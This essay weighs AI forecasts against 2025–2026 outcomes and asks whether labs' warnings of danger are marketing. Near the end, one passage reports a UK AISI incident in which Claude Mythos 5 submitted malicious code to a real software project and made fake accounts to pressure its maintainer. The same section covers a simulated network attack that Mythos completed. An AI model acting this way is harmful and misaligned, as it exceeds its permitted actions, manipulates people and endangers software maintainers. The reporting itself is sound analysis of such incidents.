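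The premise that forecasts tend to underestimate AI is true of most benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022, which were often far too low. It is much less true of forecasts for 2025, as one would expect once forecasters know about the bias. A listener who corrects for the bias when the forecaster has already done so will overshoot.

### Schrittwieser's predictions for 2026

Julian Schrittwieser works at Anthropic and earlier helped build DeepMind's game-playing systems. His September 2025 post "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" compares people who dismiss AI because of its current mistakes with people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because case numbers were still small. When something doubles at regular intervals, its present size is a poor guide to its size in a year.

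His main evidence was the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written

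P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Demanding more reliability shortens it a great deal. For GPT-5, tdo gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full days (eight working hours) by the middle of 2026. METR had estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's horizon to eight hours would have taken until late August 2026, so he was predicting slightly faster progress than the trend.

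He was still too cautious. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a Planned Obsolescence post by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

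METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

Cotra's forecasts illustrate the risk of correcting for past errors. In January 2026 she guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. After the February result she raised her guess to more than 100. METR's November figure of roughly 40 hours is at the top of her first range and less than half her second guess, though METR had added more open-ended tasks by then, which complicates the comparison.

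The doubling rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty about human times, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician William Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He shows that tasks in METR's data that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it doesn't explain the recent part, where progress sped up on the longer and harder tasks.

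METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, and its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. OpenAI has published figures for real work, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. On that evidence, agents at OpenAI still failed more often than not on tasks that take most of a day. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may not be due only to better models, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over.

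Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those agents could handle inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Some of the gap may come from researchers giving agents vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. But the gap is too big to ignore, and he thinks it is growing.

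Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He relied on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. On that test the prediction came true within three months, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. The prediction looks weaker on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two best on its capabilities index, tasks that its own staff do, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch is only one employer, but its tasks are closer to a job than GDPval's are.

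METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that the best model was still "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Schrittwieser was right about the speed of progress but too quick to equate it with expert work.

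### Missed forecasts from the labs

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University who studies technology and politics, conceded Newton's main point, that sceptics had been slow to admit how fast AI was improving. But in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he asked why only sceptics should be held accountable for their errors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk has promised self-driving Teslas for more than a decade. Karpf suggested judging failed predictions more harshly when the people who made them have more power, because an executive's forecast can raise billions that nobody has to return if it proves wrong.

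His rule is sensible for deciding whom to hold to account but poor for deciding what to believe, because the extra harm a powerful person's errors cause doesn't make those errors any larger. Deciding what to believe requires scoring the labs' forecasts the same way as everyone else's.

Dario Amodei's forecast about code is among the easiest to check. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12. The first deadline passed that September, and for software as a whole he was clearly wrong. In October he said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That was a much narrower claim, and even then the figure may have been too high, since an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune in January 2026 that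 AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code.

But Amodei was right about the direction, and most people who laughed at the forecast in early 2025 expected far less than what happened. His error fits the pattern Todd found, in which company leaders predict advances too early by months rather than decades. The forecast was still hype, because Amodei was selling a coding product and had little evidence for the date he gave.

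OpenAI counts one of its own forecasts as a success. In late 2025 it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had done so. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, which makes the goal easy to meet. An intern who needed help with two-thirds of their day-long assignments would still be useful, but few people hearing OpenAI's claim would picture such an intern.

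### More code, slightly more software

Even if AI wrote 90% of all code, that would not show that people gained 90% more from it. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against the claim that AI only produces junk, but weaker evidence that productivity doubled, because developers told to produce more have a reason to submit smaller or less important changes.

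MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review it and persuade somebody to use it, and faster coding does little to speed up that work.

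Defenders could answer, probably correctly, that 30% more releases is a large effect for such a new technology and that firms will reorganise around it. But these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capability is well ahead of its effects. The track-record argument is weak against people who hold that view, because they never said that models would fail to write code.

### Mathematics from October 2025 to November 2026

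Mathematics is the best subject for testing the argument, because a proof is either right or wrong and nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem.

On 17 October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems among the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, marks a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, and he had missed these papers. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

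Critics were right to call Weil's claim hype. It was false, it benefited his company, and an email to Bloom would have prevented it. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which is hard when the literature is scattered, but it had not made a discovery.

Anyone who concluded in late 2025 that AI could not do original mathematics was wrong within three months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the startup Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, called the result a milestone but warned that many of the remaining Erdős problems were obscure and might be easy.

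Sceptics continued to find weak claims about AI. Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (September 2026) that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they appeared. Whatever the merits of their examples, the article gave readers a poor idea of what would happen over the next two months.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. This time OpenAI's claim came with proofs that others could read and, for about 45% of the papers, code that a computer could check. Outsiders also knew how often the model had failed. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*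 (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in 11. The three withdrawals are embarrassing, but they don't put the other 719 manuscripts in doubt.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach at first but falling behind the model near the end. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

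That proof came thirteen months after Weil's post. The critics who exposed Weil were right that the evidence didn't support his claim about one model. But this gave them almost no basis for predicting how good the next models would be, because a company that exaggerates can also be improving quickly. The habit of checking was still worth keeping, because a mathematician who required an independent check of every AI proof would have rejected Weil's claim in October 2025 and accepted Alpöge's a day after its release.

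## The argument that warnings of danger are not advertising

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will kill everyone, so disputes about AI's dangers often turn into disputes about motives. One large dispute began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within days, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging companies and governments to slow AI development together. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman also urged caution. Many critics thought the companies were advertising.

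### Power, distraction and capture

Some critics say that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Emily Bender made this argument about warnings of extinction, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia later made a similar one about cybersecurity. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were discussing cybersecurity so much because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). By 15 September he was calling the labs' worries "made up", according to Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026).

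Others say the warnings distract from present harms. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people who debate apocalypse and redemption overlook data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped by an industry, or its largest firms, to serve their own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he also used the phrase for Amodei's latest plan. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson cites the American board that once regulated airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. On the left, Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There’s a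 Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, pointed out in 2021 that critics can do a company's advertising for it. He called this "criti-hype", criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and spreads it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who feared that emotion-recognition software would help governments spot dissidents with great accuracy. His fear took for granted the makers' claim that the software could read emotions. Vinsel's point is a good reason to find out what a system can do before fearing it, but it doesn't justify assuming that the system can't do what its makers claim.

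The blogger Scott Alexander answered all these critics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander helped write the AI 2027 scenario, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check his premises.

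### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the sample as people who had published at top AI venues. Alexander says that most were academics and that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered.

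The wording includes futures in which people survive but lose control, so the result doesn't mean that half of researchers fear extinction. Small changes in the question also affect the result. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave each participant one of three versions, and the share who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. The median answer to the version that asked only about "future AI advances" was 5%, which would still be an extraordinary risk for any industry to take. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave high estimates.

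People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer surveys about it. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%, but a 15% rate is still low enough to allow considerable bias. If half of the respondents were worried, and worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share would be a third. For it to be only a tenth, they would have to be nine times as likely to respond, which is hard to believe.

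The survey can't show that outsiders are just as concerned, though, and other evidence suggests they may be less so. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI would improve itself explosively. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

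Expert opinion may still be wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, so some may be worried or unworried without having looked closely at the arguments. But the surveys are enough to refute the claim that companies invented the worry.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, and says neither "was affiliated with a major AI company". That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. Hinton said he left mainly so he could criticise Google freely, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025). His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but Bengio, a university professor, is the better example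 of an outsider. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried about the dangers Hinton and Bengio warn of.

### Warnings that came before the companies

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is stronger. A 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013 records him discussing strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a small nonprofit devoted to the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei was then a scientist working outside the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate on safety. He proposed similar cooperation in September 2026, when far more money was at stake.

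Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but three months later he proposed to Elon Musk the project that became OpenAI. Musk had given $10 million in January of that year for research on keeping AI beneficial. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) uses the gift to rebut the accusation that Musk warned about AI to increase sales, because the gift came two years before anyone made that accusation. But the timing supports this rebuttal only if Musk had no AI to sell when he gave the money, and Tesla was already developing driver-assistance software.

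Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If the warnings were advertising, they should be stronger in public than in private. Coxon also probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) objects that Coxon seems to have been there for only a few months and has given few details of what he saw.

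This evidence makes it very likely that Amodei means what he says, but he could still be wrong, even though he has held the belief for 13 years. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, a reply to Amodei's essay, the lawyer Preston Byrne writes that there is "no evidence" AI will destroy humanity (Byrne, 2026). That goes too far, because evidence about a future event can only be indirect, and tests of today's models provide some.

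The founders' agreement that AI will be enormously powerful is also weak evidence for that claim. People who expect AI to transform or end civilisation have much more reason to start a company to build superintelligence than people who expect it to matter about as much as spreadsheets. So most heads of AI companies would believe the claim even if it were false.

People can also sincerely believe claims that make them money. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" and was also a genuine techno-optimist. Amodei could likewise be sincerely worried while his worries help his company. In August Huang said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but in September he told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, as Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.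 That claim is hype by the usual definition, because nobody has evidence for a probability of exactly zero and the claim benefits a company that sells more chips when AI grows faster.

### Would the warnings work as a sales plan?

Alexander is mostly right that extinction would be a strange thing to advertise. A company can show that its model is powerful by letting people use it, without telling customers that it might kill them. Lab leaders do sometimes use menace as marketing, as Altman did when he posted a picture of the Death Star before GPT-5's launch. But marketing is unlikely to explain why another Anthropic researcher wrote, after Coxon resigned, that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system reliably do what people want.

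In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about AI's benefits, Amodei explained why he had previously dwelt on the dangers and said little about the benefits. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, whereas deliberate effort could reduce the risks. He also feared that an AI company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist, and he disliked grandiose or science-fiction talk about the future. These reasons are plausible, although someone who only wanted to look trustworthy would behave the same way.

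Amodei has been less restrained since. Even *We Must Pace the Frontier* predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Bender's argument is somewhat persuasive here, because Amodei's hopes and fears both depend on AI becoming enormously powerful soon.

Amodei's September proposals would burden the leading labs, whereas regulatory capture requires rules that help the companies asking for them. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that he wanted independent evaluators to have offices, badges and "ongoing, employee-like access" inside each lab, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he added mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though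 he opposed a general pause. Such rules would affect the companies with the strongest models first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, as did Huang, so the industry's largest companies evidently disagree about whether the rules would help them.

The charge fits Anthropic's draft legislation better. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Merchant (2026) considers it a bad joke in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Views on AI aren't binary* had warned in 2023 that companies could avoid regulation of "lesser" technologies by calling for rules on extreme dangers, and this threshold would have roughly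 that effect.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang had claimed a month earlier that the labs were really asking for relief from existing laws. He was partly right about this bill. Amodei can sincerely fear a catastrophe while his company seeks the mildest law it can accept, so Noah's position, that the danger needs regulation that the labs don't write, is more sensible than Sacks's.

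### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from harms AI causes today. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

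Experiments support their doubts. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

Newspapers and legislators, however, have less time than survey respondents. Shultz complains that two investigations in September, one into the labs' military contracts and the other into Anthropic's monitoring of anti-AI activists, were crowded out by news of a mathematical breakthrough and Coxon's posts. That is a drawback of the warnings, but it doesn't show that a company planned the distraction, since Coxon was attacking his former employers.

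### Mythos and Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave several dozen organisations access so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had taken a comparable approach in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

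Altman nonetheless called Anthropic's warning "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to someone who announces a bomb and then sells shelters. He had a commercial reason to say so, but Anthropic did stand to gain, because it offered participants up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge them after that. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. The restriction is an example, because most researchers could not examine the model behind the claims.

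In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with nothing to sell, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. The security firm AISLE then reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when shown the relevant code. That makes Mythos look less exceptional, but much of the work of finding a flaw is locating the relevant code in a large program.

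The institute later got more direct evidence of danger from a newer version. In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) and said no harm resulted. One incident under those conditions is weak evidence about extinction, but sceptics should want this kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on anything Amodei says.

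Anthropic's warning about Mythos has held up better than Glasswing, its remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports may concern trivial flaws, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't fix thousands of flaws as fast as a model finds them. But Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, and seven months later they had fixed about 4% of the flaws on the list.
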